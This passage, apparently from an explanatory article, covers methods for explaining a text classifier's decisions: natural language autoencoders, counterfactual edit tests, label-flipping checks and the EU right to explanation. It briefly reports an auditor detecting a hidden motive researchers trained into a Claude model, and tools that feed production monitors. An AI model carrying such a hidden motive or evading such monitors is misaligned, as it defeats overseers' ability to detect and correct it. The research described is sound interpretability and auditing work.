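$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - r(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.8, and the descriptions reduce this to 0.24, the share is 0.7. The share was typically between 0.3 and 0.4 with the summaries alone, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. At least a fifth of the variation was therefore still missing from the text.

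The method takes a lot of compute. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 large chips. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so explaining one hidden state can take longer than writing a reasoning chain.

The reward does not require a description to be true, and an invented detail does not lower it if the reconstructor ignores that detail. For the amoxicillin listing, the verbalizer might write that someone is giving away antibiotics and that a moderator is about to reject the post, then add a pharmacy that is not in the listing.

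### True themes and false details

Some evidence suggests that the descriptions capture information a model later uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's hidden state. The model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

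The descriptions have also helped with investigations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the team to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated but the answer had not. In a more controlled test, an automatic auditor looked for a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a smaller Claude model. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and less than 3% without one, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

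Individual claims in a description are much less reliable than its general themes. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an autoencoder named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true when they recurred at neighbouring tokens, so they read descriptions from several positions and give little weight to a detail that appears only once.

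More training may not reduce false claims. Some researchers found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen slows that increase by having the reconstructor model a range of possible hidden states instead of a single one.

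Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead had another model reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. Adding this reward in a short final stage of training made the claims substantially more accurate. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, presumably because a vague claim is hard to mark as false.

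### Content without causes

Even an accurate list of what a hidden state contains may not explain the label. For the amoxicillin listing, the list could include an antibiotic, a giveaway and a likely rejection. The moderator still wouldn't know whether the antibiotic or the giveaway had led to the rejection.

Bazzani and Mossing tested for this directly. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 exam questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the autoencoder's description whether the square had caused the error. The judge's accuracy improved during the first 100 training steps but not over the next 400, and none of their improvements to the method helped on this task.

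Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found something similar with ordinary chatbot conversations. When Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether edits to a prompt would change the chatbot's behaviour, it did no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the conversation alone. The same was true of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four authors had helped to develop activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

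The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases.

A fine-tuned classifier may be easier to study with these tools than an ordinary chatbot. The tools do help with models that researchers have fine-tuned for one narrow habit, because the habit tends to show up in the descriptions as content that has no source in the prompt. A builder could therefore translate the classifier's hidden states for a free sofa listing. If the description at "free to collect" mentioned medicine, that would strongly suggest the shortcut. None of these tests used a classifier trained on bare labels, though, so the idea needs checking before anyone relies on it.

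Both tools read the hidden state directly, so they also work on a classifier with a head. However, a translator trained on the original model may not accurately describe the hidden states of the fine-tuned one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between versions of Claude but didn't study it carefully. With an autoencoder, a builder can compare the share of variance explained on the original model's hidden states and on the classifier's. If the share is much lower on the classifier's, the descriptions are missing much of what fine-tuning changed.

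In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that such tools are forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A moderation service should be at least as cautious, and use a translation to decide what to test next.

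### Predicting the label after an edit

The best single test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the classifier will do with a slightly different listing. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. The test works for all four procedures because any explanation can be checked as a claim about the classifier's behaviour, however the text was produced.

Suppose one explanation of the amoxicillin label is "it offers prescription medicine" and another is "it is free to collect".

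| Edit to the listing | Prediction from "prescription medicine" | Prediction from "free to collect" | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "free to collect" becomes "£5" | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| "amoxicillin" becomes "multivitamins" | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| "sealed" becomes "opened" | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The explanation about medicine gets one prediction right out of three, and the one about the price gets all three. But a reader with no explanation would probably also assume that the medicine mattered, and would also get one right. The useful measure is therefore the difference an explanation makes:

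$$\text{uplift} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

The explanation about medicine has an uplift of zero, and the one about the price has an uplift of 67 points. Without the baseline, a builder could credit an explanation for predictions that anyone would have made from common sense.

The choice of edits matters as much as the number. Changing "sealed" to "opened" doesn't distinguish the two explanations, and both would score well on a test full of such edits. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues drew their edits from hypotheses the investigator had thought worth testing. They counted an edit as effective if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less. A builder can sort edits in a similar way by how much they change the classifier's score, leaving out those with middling effects.

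### Removing the evidence and flipping the label

A quicker check is to replace the words the explanation cites and run the classifier again. If the explanation cites "amoxicillin" and the label stays the same when "multivitamins" takes its place, the explanation is probably wrong, unless another word in the text, such as "antibiotic", was enough to produce the same label. Replacing unrelated words as well gives a baseline, because if the classifier changes its label after almost any edit, every explanation would seem to pass the test.

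To test the explainer rather than the classifier, the builder can flip the label, telling the explainer that the classifier marked the amoxicillin listing "safe" and asking why. A separate model might write, "The capsules are sealed, the drug is a common one, and no money changes hands." If it justifies the false label as readily as the real one, its explanations come from the label it was given, and it would have justified any mistake. If the classifier writes its own explanations, the builder can run the same test by overwriting the generated label before asking for a reason.

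An explanation that stays the same after the label is flipped isn't necessarily better, because the explainer may have ignored the label and just described the listing. The most reassuring response is an objection that the label doesn't fit, though a capable outsider could raise that objection too. An autoencoder never receives a label, so the equivalent test is to give it a hidden state from a different listing. If the description hardly changes, it wasn't based on the hidden state.

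In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2021) argued that a rationale can be faithful only if the process that produces it is related to the process that produces the label. They tested for this link in T5 models trained to generate both, using common-sense questions and questions about how two sentences relate. Labels and rationales began to fail at similar levels of input noise. The input words that most influenced the label also mattered for the rationale.

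They present this link as necessary for faithfulness, not as proof of it. Their models had also learned labels and rationales together, so the result doesn't extend to a classifier that learned only labels and has to explain them later. The noise test is also fairly easy to pass, because enough noise will ruin the output of any two models that read the same text. It is better at detecting a bad explainer, such as one whose reasons remain fluent and unchanged after noise has reversed the classifier's label.

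### What an affected person may be owed

Some people in the European Union have a legal right to an explanation of an automated decision. EU data protection law entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice ruled on this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment, and the customer wanted to know how the assessment worked.

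The court held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

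The right covers decisions about a person that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Removing one listing for leftover capsules probably doesn't qualify, but closing the account of someone who lives off their sales might.

The court didn't consider explanations from language models, but the words "actually applied" are a problem for most of them. A reason from the original model or a separate one describes how another system might have decided. A reason from the classifier and a translation of its hidden states are both unverified claims. The formula $Wh + b$, with the weights of the classification head, is exactly what the classifier applied, but the customer would learn nothing from it.

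A post-hoc explanation could come much closer if it reported changes to the input that had been tested on the classifier. A lender might write, "With a yearly income of €30,000 instead of €25,000, the system would have approved your application." The lender can check this by running the classifier again, and the applicant can understand it without knowing about hidden states. This explanation might not satisfy a court on its own, because the applicant may also need to know which other data the system used.

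Such a statement can be true but misleading. If a different postcode would also have reversed the decision, a lender that mentions only income hides the fact the applicant has most reason to contest. The lender should test changes to every kind of data the classifier receives, keep the results, and tell the applicant about each change that would have altered the outcome.
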